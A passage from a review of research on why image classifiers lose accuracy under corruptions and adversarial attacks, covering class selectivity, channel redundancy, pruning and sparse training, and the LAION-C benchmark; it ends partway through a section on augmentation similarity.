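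| Network and test | Accuracy, full version | Accuracy, workshop version | Corrupted accuracy divided by clean, workshop version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet-C | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet-C | 14 of 15 | – | – |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10-C | 14 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

For ResNet-20, the two versions give conflicting results for five corruption types, so the effect on those types is probably small. The results for Tiny ImageNet-C are more consistent.

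Dividing by clean accuracy matters because lower selectivity can also make a network better at classifying clean images. The ratio doesn't fully control for clean accuracy, since more accurate networks tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy under corruption, as ResNet-50 did compared with AlexNet. Very selective ResNet-18 networks also seemed to keep a larger share, but Leavitt and Morcos suspect that this is because they were already close to guessing on clean images and had little accuracy left to lose. The photographs in Tiny ImageNet-C also differ from those in the Tiny ImageNet test set, so the drop in accuracy between the two may not be entirely due to corruption.

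The 3.5-point gain increased the number of correct answers by a quarter, but the best ResNet-18 still misclassified 83% of the corrupted images. Changing the training images has had much larger effects on other benchmarks. In tests by Erichson and colleagues, for example, AugMix raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 15 points.

Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with AugMix and found that it lowered selectivity by about as much as setting α to −0.1 or −0.2. They conclude that lower selectivity makes networks robust and that robustness also lowers selectivity. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because AugMix changes the training images and could affect selectivity and robustness separately. The comparison also suggests that lower selectivity explains little of AugMix's benefit, since even the much stronger penalty of α = −2 added only 3.5 points on Tiny ImageNet-C.

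### The opposite result under attack

High selectivity hurt performance on corrupted images but helped against adversarial attacks. Leavitt and Morcos used one attack that changes every pixel in a single step and another that takes many small steps, up to a total of 16/255 of the brightness range. As the attacks grew stronger, the more selective ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks kept more of their accuracy. The pattern was less consistent in ResNet-20, where the highest selectivity had already seriously hurt performance on clean images.

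Some networks resist attacks only because their gradients mislead the attacker. To check for this, the researchers created attack images using ordinary networks and tested the other networks on them. Selective networks still did better at high attack strengths, so misleading gradients can't fully explain their resistance.

The outputs of selective networks also had a smaller slope with respect to the pixels, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues mean by a stable network. Yet these networks did worse on noise, blur and fog, so a measure based on the slope at the clean image would wrongly rank them above less selective networks for common corruptions.

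Low selectivity doesn't help with every kind of difficult natural image either. Accuracy was about the same for every α on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

#### Dimensionality

To explain the opposite results, Leavitt and Morcos counted how many directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer's outputs. The count was higher in networks with low selectivity, in the first nine layers of ResNet-18 and throughout ResNet-20. They then subtracted each network's outputs for damaged images from its outputs for clean ones and counted the directions in the differences. This count was also higher in networks with low selectivity, and attacks increased it more in the early layers than common corruptions did.

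The researchers suggest that an attacker can target the directions that determine the label, so a network with more of these directions gives the attacker more options. Common corruptions aren't targeted, and much of the change they cause may fall in directions that don't affect the answer. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers changed selectivity, not dimensionality, so the number of directions could be a side effect rather than the cause.

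Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, changed the number of directions more directly and found that having more could make networks more resistant to attack. They borrowed a pattern from recordings of the mouse visual cortex, where the variance in the *n*th strongest direction is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. In a layer of 2,000 units that followed this rule exactly, about 880 directions would account for 90% of the variance, compared with six if the variance fell as 1/*n*².

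Nassar and colleagues used a penalty to push a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units towards the 1/*n* pattern. The network then used many more directions than an ordinary one and classified handwritten digits more accurately under both kinds of attack. But when they made all directions in the middle layer of a deeper network equally strong, that network became more fragile. Using more directions can therefore help or harm robustness, depending on the starting network and how the variance is distributed. These networks are also much simpler than a ResNet trained on photographs, which may explain part of the disagreement with Leavitt and Morcos.

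### Why low selectivity is not the same as redundancy

A network can spread information across channels without copying any of it. Suppose a layer must distinguish cats, dogs, cars and ships, and each channel is either on or off. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Channels | Selectivity index | Does the label survive the loss of any one channel? |
|---|---|---|
| One for cats, one for dogs, one for cars | 1 | No |
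| Two copies of each of these three | 1 | Yes |
| One for cats and dogs, one for cats and cars | 0.5 | No |
| Two copies of each of these two | 0.5 | Yes |

In the first and third rows, the layer identifies a ship when every channel is inactive. Copying the channels protects the label in both cases but leaves the selectivity index unchanged. Penalising selectivity therefore does not directly encourage a network to copy channels.

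The dimensionality results suggest that networks with low selectivity, the more robust ones, had fewer redundant units in their early layers by Casper and colleagues' measure, because those layers' outputs varied along more directions. These networks could still have encoded the label in several different subsets of channels, since a channel's output can vary in ways unrelated to the class. But linear copies of channels in the early layers are unlikely to explain their better accuracy on corrupted images.

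A different explanation is that the shift in batch normalization can lower a channel's selectivity by adding a constant to its output. If a channel's average output is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, its selectivity index is 1. Adding 1 to every output lowers the index to 1/3, but the channel still carries the same information, and the next layer can subtract the constant.

Such a shift could protect the signal. In the earlier low-contrast example, outdated statistics left only about 2% of a channel's values above zero. A shift of 1 would raise the channel's mean from −0.8 to 0.2, and about 69% of the values would stay positive. The penalty might therefore have improved robustness by keeping more values above zero rather than by spreading class information. Comparing the learned shifts in networks trained with different values of α would help test this.

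The experiments also didn't vary width. If spreading information across channels reduces the damage from corruptions, a penalty on selectivity should help more in networks with more channels. Training networks of different widths, each with several values of α, would test this. Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results may be specific to their networks and datasets, and they call applying the penalty to datasets with many classes an open problem. All three of their networks were convolutional, so the results may not apply to vision transformers.

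### When redundant cues in the image do harm

The workshop paper *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* has a title that seems to contradict the idea that redundancy protects a network. Modas (2022) makes the same claim in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, but the redundant features in his experiment are cues in the image, not channels.

He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including on images with their fine detail removed and on images with their colour removed. He also used AugMix without the part that rewards similar predictions for different copies of an image. The table shows per cent accuracy on clean images and on selected corruption types from CIFAR-10-C.

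| | Ordinary images | Fine detail removed | Colour removed | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.1 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 69.6 |
| Impulse noise | 54.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 77.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.0 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 64.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.9 | 90.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 |
| Fog | 88.0 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Contrast | 76.1 | 68.8 | 78.4 | 83.6 |
| Average of 15 types | 72.5 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 82.8 |

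Removing fine detail raised average accuracy on corrupted images by more than 7 points. The largest gain was 34 points, on glass blur. But accuracy fell on fog and low contrast, as it did when Yin and colleagues filtered their images. Modas takes the average gain to confirm that redundant features can hurt.

Colour also helps predict the label, but removing it lowered average accuracy by about 6 points. Whether a network does better without a cue depends on the corruption and on what other cues it can use. Fine detail was not completely redundant, because removing it lowered accuracy on clean images by 3 points. Modas warns that the benefit of removing fine detail may be specific to CIFAR-10, since he had found that ImageNet classifiers already ignore much of the high-frequency content.

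An extra cue can help or harm a classifier, depending on the corruption. In an invented example, a network tells cats from dogs by adding two cues, the animal's outline and its fur texture. On a clean image, each cue contributes +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the sign of the total decides the label. If noise leaves the outline intact but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 to the texture, the network mislabels about 25% of the images, while a network that uses only the outline makes no mistakes. If a corruption instead removes the outline and spares the texture, the network with both cues is always right, and the outline-only network can only guess.

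Even with 100 identical channels for each cue, the network still mislabels about 25% of the noisy images, because the texture channels all make the same error. The harm comes from the weight the network gives to a fragile cue, not from the number of channels that carry it.

Modas's result is therefore compatible with the idea that redundant channels protect a network. It would conflict with that idea if wider networks relied more on fragile cues, because the harm from those cues could then outweigh any benefit from the extra channels. His comparison can't test whether wider networks do, because every network in it had the same width.

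### Redundancy in adversarially trained networks

Two studies of adversarial training seem to disagree about whether robust networks are more or less redundant. Both use "robust" to mean resistant to attacks, and neither changed redundancy directly.

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, compared the outputs of channels in the same layer for the same image. If **a** and **b** list the outputs of two channels at every position, their cosine similarity is

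$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a^{T}\mathbf b}{\|\mathbf a\|\,\|\mathbf b\|}.$$

Carletti and colleagues grouped channels with a similarity above 0.95 and counted every channel in a group of two or more as redundant. Adversarially trained networks had more redundant channels than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, especially the larger networks. Among ordinary networks, wide ones had more redundant channels than narrow ones, which agrees with what Casper and colleagues found.

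One might take this as evidence that redundancy makes networks robust. Carletti and colleagues looked for redundancy partly because of error-correcting codes, but they also see a drawback in similar channels, which leave a network with fewer distinct ones. This may help explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images.

Their measure can also indicate redundancy where there is none. For example, two channels with outputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) at four positions are uncorrelated and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding 5 to every output raises the similarity to 0.99, but the correlation is still zero. The same study found that adversarially trained networks have more channels that are active at almost every position in every image, so some of the extra similarity may come from higher outputs overall rather than shared information. Using correlation instead would remove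 this effect.

The opposite finding comes from Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*. They define the redundancy of a network's features *T(X)* as the entropy beyond the minimum needed to predict the label *Y*:

$$R=H\big(T(X)\big)-H\big(T_{Y}^{\min}(X)\big).$$

Here *T*ᵐⁱⁿ stands for features that keep all the information about the label and as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with different proportions of adversarial images, then estimated the entropy of the last layer's feature maps. Networks that resisted attacks better had feature maps with lower entropy, which the team interprets as lower redundancy.

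The table below shows that the two measures respond to different things. The label is one bit, such as cat or dog, and a second bit describes the background, which is unrelated to the label. The last two columns give the result under each team's definition.

| Channels | Channels that duplicate another | Entropy beyond the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One that equals the label | 0 | 0 bits |
| Ten that equal the label | 10 | 0 bits |
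| One that equals the label, one that equals the background | 0 | 1 bit |

Channels that copy one another add no entropy, because any one of them determines the rest. Redundancy in the 2018 definition means information that has nothing to do with the label. Modas uses the word in yet another sense, for cues that predict the label. Both studies could be right, because adversarial training may discard irrelevant detail and copy what remains.

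The entropy result also has other possible explanations. Lower entropy could mean that a network has lost useful information as well as irrelevant information. Wang and colleagues also measured entropy only on attack images that had fooled the network, so they used different images for each network. A robust network is harder to fool, and the few images that fool it may be unusual.

Tests using changes that no attacker has optimised are more relevant to common corruptions. Carletti and colleagues ran one such test on adversarially trained networks by drawing a coloured frame around each image. On ImageNet, a frame five pixels wide covers less than 9% of the picture and leaves the object easy to recognise, but it lowered the accuracy of these networks more than twice as much as that of ordinary ones. They attribute this to a stronger reliance on colour. If the similar channels in adversarially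 trained networks all respond to the overall colour of the image, a frame would disturb them together.

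## Removing weights and channels as a test of the redundancy explanation

If spare capacity protects a network against corruption, pruning the network should reduce its accuracy on corrupted images before it reduces its accuracy on clean ones. This result would only weakly support the explanation, because networks tend to be less certain about corrupted images, and almost any change to the weights is therefore likely to alter more labels on those images than on clean ones. It would be more telling if a network lost half its weights and stayed just as accurate on corrupted images, because those weights can't have been protecting it.

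Only removing whole channels tests channel redundancy directly. Most pruning experiments instead remove individual weights, which tests whether the network needs all its connections. In the opening example, halving the channels in every layer of the wider network cuts its weights from 94,304 to 24,112. Setting 74% of the individual weights to zero leaves about the same number of nonzero weights but keeps all 224 channels, each with fewer inputs.

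### Training with half of the weights missing

Dynamic sparse training keeps a share of the weights at zero throughout training but keeps changing which ones. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, compared it with ordinary dense training, which uses every weight. One of their methods, Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), works as follows:

1. Choose at random which weights are active, and set the rest to zero.
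2. Train the active weights in the usual way for a fixed number of steps. For CIFAR images this was 500 steps, or one pass through the training set.
3. Drop the active weights that are closest to zero, about 10% of them.
4. Activate the same number of weights at random positions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

In a layer with 18,432 weights, SET at 50% sparsity keeps 9,216 active and replaces about 920 of them at each update, so training tests many more connections than the network has at any one time. Three other methods regrow weights differently or vary how many they keep. RigL activates the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change would affect the training loss most. MEST keeps some extra weights for part of training, and GraNet starts with more active weights and gradually reduces their number.

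A ResNet-34 trained with SET at 50% sparsity was more accurate than its dense counterpart on 18 of the 19 corruption types in CIFAR-100-C. The table shows average accuracy (%) on corrupted data for the other three methods, which all use gradients to regrow weights. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, and the network in the last row recognises actions in videos.

| Network and test | Sparsity (%) | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
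|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 73.32 | 73.64 | 73.47 | 73.32 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 51.65 | 52.56 | 52.56 | 51.78 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Tiny ImageNet-C | 40 | 15.42 | 16.46 | 16.50 | 15.82 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 10 | 38.38 | 38.70 | 38.64 | 38.72 |
| DeiT-base, ImageNet-C | 10 | 54.68 | 54.73 | 55.15 | 54.94 |
| 3D ResNet-50, corrupted videos | 10 | 51.14 | 52.71 | 53.00 | 53.57 |

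Wu and colleagues write that every method beat dense training in all nine of their main tests, although one of the 27 comparisons is a tie. The gains are consistent but small, at most about 1.1 percentage points on images, and the summary gives no error bars. Mixup helped more, raising a dense ResNet-34 from 51.7% to 54.8% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, while SET without Mixup reached 52.6%. When both used Mixup, SET's advantage over dense training shrank to 0.2 points.

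A small gain on corrupted images could come from a classifier that is better overall, and Wu and colleagues don't tabulate the classifiers' accuracy on clean images. Two of their other tests suggest that overall improvement doesn't fully explain the gain. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, the sparse networks scored between 71.6% and 72.1%, and the dense one scored 71.8%. In a network that labels every pixel of an image, SET at 10% sparsity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 76.8% to 77.4%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 85.7%.

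Some of MEST's largest gains were under noise. At the highest severity, it improved ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian and impulse noise by nearly 25%. This is a relative figure, so a rise from 8% to 10% correct would count as a 25% gain.

The researchers think that sparsity acts as regularization and makes a network rely less on fine detail. To test this, they removed either the high or the low frequencies from clean test images. Sparse and dense networks did about equally well without low frequencies, but the sparse networks did better without high ones. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that networks less sensitive to high-frequency changes are more robust to noise. But the filtering experiment doesn't show that lower reliance on fine detail caused the gains. It also doesn't separate the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of repeatedly replacing them. That would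 require a comparison with networks whose zero weights stay in the same places throughout training.

The main result still counts against a simple version of the redundancy explanation. These networks were no less robust without 10% to 50% of their weights, so they did not need those weights to maintain their robustness.

### Why earlier pruning studies disagree

Most earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned ResNet-50 networks gradually during training by setting the smallest weights to zero. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and on selected corruptions. The last column divides the odds of a correct answer without pruning by the odds at 90% sparsity, so a larger number means more damage.

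| | No pruning | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 1.24 |
| Brightness | 69.5 | 67.5 | 64.1 | 1.27 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 54.5 | 50.4 | 1.27 |
| Contrast | 42.3 | 41.3 | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 1.23 |
| JPEG compression | 65.8 | 63.5 | 60.6 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 1.70 |
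| Shot noise | 43.8 | 39.9 | 30.8 | 1.75 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 37.9 | 25.3 | 2.16 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. Their figures support this for noise but hardly for anything else. On the nine other corruption types they list, pruning lowered the odds of a correct classification by a factor of 1.18 to 1.28, about the same as on clean images. The largest loss they highlight is a relative drop of 40%, which they attribute to shot noise. In their table, that drop is for impulse noise, where accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

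They also looked for clean test images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, and asked 85 volunteers to describe a sample. Visible flaws such as blur, low contrast or overlaid text appeared in 13.7% of the affected images and 14.4% of the others, so images that were already slightly damaged were no more likely to be affected by pruning. The affected images more often had wrong labels, several objects, or classes that are hard to tell apart.

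Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how much of a network they could remove before it did noticeably worse. They call this the prune potential:

$$P(D)=\max_{c}\left\{1-\frac{\|c\|_0}{\|\theta\|_0}\;:\;E_D(c\odot\hat\theta)-E_D(\theta)\le 0.5\%\right\}.$$

Here θ holds the original weights, θ̂ the weights after retraining, and *c* is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which weights remain. The symbol ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and *E*_D is the error rate on test set *D*. A prune potential of 80% means the network can lose 80% of its weights while its error rate rises by at most half a percentage point.

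A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 had a prune potential of 84.9% on clean images but only 66.7% on average over the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at severity 3. Under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, the prune potential fell almost to zero, so nearly any pruning made the network worse. Under JPEG compression, pruning reduced accuracy much as it did on clean images. Both teams thus found the loss of robustness that the redundancy explanation predicts, mainly under noise.

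#### Networks that gained from pruning

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) suspected that the pruning methods were at fault. They applied six methods to five VGG and ResNet-style networks at sparsities from 50% to 95%, trained five copies for each setting, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | What it does | Effect on accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|
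| Fine-tuning | Prunes once after training, then trains a little more | Loss, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Removes small weights throughout training | Loss, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Returns the surviving weights to values from early in training and retrains, repeatedly | Moderate gain |
| Learning rate rewinding | Keeps the surviving weights but restarts the learning rate schedule, repeatedly | Moderate gain |
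| Edge-popup | Leaves weights at their random starting values and learns which to keep | Larger gain |
| Biprop | Does the same, but with only two possible weight values | Larger gain |

The pruning method matters more here than the number of weights, because at equal sparsity some methods lowered the error rate and others raised it. Diffenderfer and colleagues also added single waves to the test images, as Yin and colleagues had done. With 80% of the weights removed, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error rate at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 points for some waves, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10 points for others.

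Hooker and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning, which plausibly explains this part of the disagreement. The level of sparsity explains some more of it. In the ImageNet results, accuracy under the three kinds of noise fell by 3 to 4 points at 70% sparsity and by 13 to 17 points at 90%, while the dynamic methods did well at 10% to 50%. High sparsity isn't always harmful, though. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a small fully connected network trained with SET at 95% sparsity classified 25.6% of corrupted clothing pictures correctly, compared with 19.8% after dense training.

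The results from *Lost in Pruning* are harder to reconcile. After each round of pruning, Liebenwein and colleagues retrained their networks with the full original learning rate schedule, which is essentially learning rate rewinding. Yet they found a loss in robustness where Diffenderfer and colleagues found a gain. The two teams used different networks and measures. An average over 15 corruption types can rise even if accuracy under noise falls, while prune potential drops sharply as soon as pruning lowers accuracy under one corruption by more than half a point. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither team tested this.

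The best clue to what a large network contributes comes from edge-popup and biprop, which at high sparsity produced more robust networks when the starting network was larger. These methods remove most of the starting network's weights before the pruned network is tested on corrupted images, so the removed weights can't be cancelling its errors. They seem to help by giving the method more connections to choose from. A large network can therefore help training find a robust solution without providing any backup at test time.

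#### Gains that may come from extra training

A more recent comparison also appears to favour pruning. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) compressed ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 networks adapted to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They removed 50% of the weights (pruning), stored the weights as 8-bit integers (quantization), or limited the weights to 16 shared values (clustering), and also tested combinations of these techniques. The table gives averages over the three networks, with mCE calculated relative to each uncompressed network.

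| | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C, mCE (%) | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C, mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 85.2 | 100.0 | 69.1 | 100.0 |
| Pruned | 88.2 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 98.0 |
| Quantized | 84.2 | 105.5 | 64.4 | 109.0 |
| Clustered | 87.6 | 89.6 | 69.7 | 96.5 |

Pruning lowered mCE by 12% on CIFAR-10-C, but it also lowered the error rate on clean images by about a fifth, from 14.8% to 11.8%. The pruned networks had become better classifiers overall, probably because pruning involved more training. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness, but attributing the improvement to pruning would require a comparison with uncompressed networks given the same extra training. Quantization and clustering keep every channel, so they are weak tests of channel redundancy.

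### More channels with the same number of weights

Pruning a network makes it both sparser and smaller. In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) separated these effects by holding the number of nonzero weights constant. They widened each network, set enough randomly chosen weights to zero to cancel the increase, and kept those weights at zero throughout training. When the width of a convolutional network doubles, about three quarters of the weights must be zero to restore the original number of nonzero weights.

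Ordinary comparisons of wide and narrow networks lack this control. The team tested a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 to 32,768 units, as well as VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on corrupted digits, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Accuracy on corrupted images first rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell when very few connections remained. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the rise appeared across the seven corruption types plotted for the CIFAR sets, including fog, brightness, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise.

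Timpl and colleagues also added layers while keeping the number of weights constant. Moderate increases in depth helped, but very sparse deep networks were hard to train because too few connections linked one layer to the next. VGG networks had trouble once only about 10% of their weights remained, but ResNets had less trouble, with their shortcut connections. When they instead trained a wide network fully and then removed its smallest weights without retraining, accuracy began to fall at lower sparsity.

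These results show that extra channels can help without extra weights. It is less clear whether they improve robustness itself, because accuracy on clean images seems to have followed a similar pattern and the paper doesn't calculate effective robustness. The convolutional networks also started out narrow, with 16 channels in the first layer instead of the usual 64. The benefit may not extend to networks of ordinary width, because in Strisciuglio and colleagues' tests, widening a thin network helped much more than widening a wide one.

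The team also concludes that compressed networks lose robustness because they have fewer weights, not because they are sparse. This is too general, since the networks trained with rewinding and dynamic sparse training had fewer weights than their dense versions and were at least as robust.

#### Why more channels might help without redundancy

Sparse connections could make repeated channels fail in different ways. Suppose two filters have the same weights, all of equal size, and each loses a random half of them. They now share about a quarter of the original positions, so pixel noise gives their errors a correlation of about 0.5 instead of 1. But each filter averages over half as many pixels, so on a patch of uniform brightness, the two sparse filters together suppress noise less well than one complete filter. Making copies less alike is therefore not enough to explain the benefit of a wide,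 sparse network.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) proposes an explanation that doesn't involve copies. A network often represents more features than it has neurons, so several features share a neuron and interfere with one another. Spreading the same number of non-zero weights over more neurons reduces this interference. As a simplified illustration, suppose that a network assigns each of *F* features to one of *m* neurons at random. The expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

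$$\frac{F(F-1)}{2m}.$$

With 100 features, this is about 50 pairs for 100 neurons and 25 pairs for 200 neurons. The paper supports its account with theory and with experiments on tasks whose features are known. It reports better accuracy where interference is a problem, but its main results concern interference and ordinary accuracy, not accuracy on corrupted images.

If this explanation also holds for corrupted images, extra width would help by separating features rather than repeating them. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects by comparing networks with the same number of weights unless they also measure which features the added channels represent.

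### What happens when whole channels are missing

Liebenwein and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they removed individual weights from some networks and whole filters, and therefore whole channels, from others. They repeatedly pruned and retrained both sets of networks using the same procedure. The table gives the prune potential as a percentage.

| Network and training set | Weights removed, clean | Weights removed, corrupted | Filters removed, clean | Filters removed, corrupted |
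|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WideResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

WideResNet-16-8 could lose almost as many weights on corrupted images as on clean ones, but its prune potential for filters fell by more than 10 points. A test that removes only weights would have missed most of this difference. In all three CIFAR-10 networks, some channels dispensable on clean images mattered under corruption, as the redundancy explanation predicts. WideResNet-16-8 could lose the largest share of its filters under corruption, but it differs from the other two networks in more than width.

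The ImageNet network could lose few filters without losing accuracy, even on clean images. This is consistent with the work of Doimo and colleagues, who did not find independent copies in ImageNet networks. If a network has so little channel redundancy, redundancy can't be its main protection against corruption.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because retraining after each round of pruning let the remaining filters change to make up for the missing ones. Prune potential therefore measures whether a smaller network can learn to do as well as the original, not how much information the original held in more than one channel. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine corruption types in training and retraining, the networks regained much of their lost prune potential on other corruption types. So the pruned networks had enough capacity to be robust, but without this training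 they had not learned to be. The held-out corruptions came from the same four families as the training ones, so this result may not extend to very different corruptions.

Results from dynamic sparse networks suggest, by contrast, that a network can lose some channels without losing robustness. In one layer of a ResNet-34, Wu and colleagues found that the zero weights were concentrated in particular input and output channels, so SET had nearly disconnected some channels. The network was still slightly more robust than the dense one. The researchers did not, however, count these channels or remove them separately.

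Mitra and colleagues also removed whole channels, and accuracy on corrupted images began to fall only after about 60% of them were gone. If the channels had been copies with independent errors, accuracy should have fallen much earlier. Cutting 16 such copies to 6 multiplies the variance of their average error by 2.7, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same cut raises the variance by only about 10%. The late decline therefore fits copies that largely fail together better than copies that cancel each other's errors. It also fits a pruning method that removes useless channels before useful ones.

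Removing channels at random, without retraining, would help distinguish these possibilities. If independent copies protect a network, accuracy under noise should start to fall with the first channels removed, and fall more slowly in wider networks. If the pruned channels were merely useless, random removal would soon reach useful ones and should also reduce accuracy on clean images.

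## Whether the benchmarks test corruptions the models have not seen

A score on ImageNet-C measures zero-shot robustness only if the training images contained nothing like the test corruptions. That was a fairly safe assumption when researchers trained networks on ImageNet alone. Many recent models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where grainy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs are common. A large model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen such images, whatever its architecture.

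### Corrupted photographs in web-scale training data

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage, but the search doesn't show what share of LAION such pictures make up.

LAION-C is a new benchmark built from distortions that should be rare even on the web. It is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, with a Fréchet inception distance of about 70 compared with about 40. This distance measures how much the features of two image collections differ in their averages and spread. Models had levelled off at high accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied widely.

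Neither comparison measures exposure directly, because a stronger distortion would increase the distance and lower accuracy even if LAION contained many examples of it. Li and colleagues also chose distortions that current models found difficult, and set the strongest level so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess, so the low scores are partly a result of the design. Some of the distortions may not be entirely new to the models. Glitch art is an established style, and the team based its version on a public program for making it.

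### How models and people did on LAION-C

The benchmark consists of 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with six distortions at five levels each. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept text and images. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a class.

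The table shows per cent accuracy averaged over the five levels. The "best model" for each distortion is the one with the highest published score.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | ResNet-50 | Best model | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 28.0 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 20.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
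| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes | 18.8 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes the squares of a 14 × 14 grid much lighter or darker | 23.4 | 98.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |

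EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest overall score, at 67.5%. The best human observers averaged 55.2%, and GPT-4o reached 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. Dodge and Karam ran their experiments with noise and blur in that earlier period.

The models' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions in the table. On the first three, EVA-G averaged 57.7% and the best people 64.0%. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is several people, each chosen from a group of about six.

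A model can also identify a covered object without seeing much of it. At the highest level, stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on whatever background is still visible. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different pictures. The agreement between their errors was at most about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

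Some models' training may have prepared them for distortions it did not include. EVA models are trained to predict hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest could help them recognize covered objects. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, another transformer family trained on partly hidden images, did well on stickers (43.8% for the large version) but scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, worse than ResNet-50.

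To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, the team trained one large vision transformer on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, while accuracy on clean photographs stayed above 99%. The architecture did not change, so training on the distortions can by itself add 35 to 42 points. Someone comparing models trained on different data could easily mistake such a gain for an effect of model size.

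### Measuring how close training images come to the test

Models trained only on ImageNet can also have seen images similar to the corrupted test images, because researchers often alter the training images. They normally leave out any alteration that is also a test corruption, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. In one test, they trained networks on blends of slightly shifted copies of an image, which look much like motion blur. These networks did better on motion blur although none had trained on it.

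To measure such similarities, they took a network with ordinary training and recorded how an alteration *t* changes the output of its last hidden layer, *g*, on average over a set of images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[g(t(x))-g(x)\big].$$

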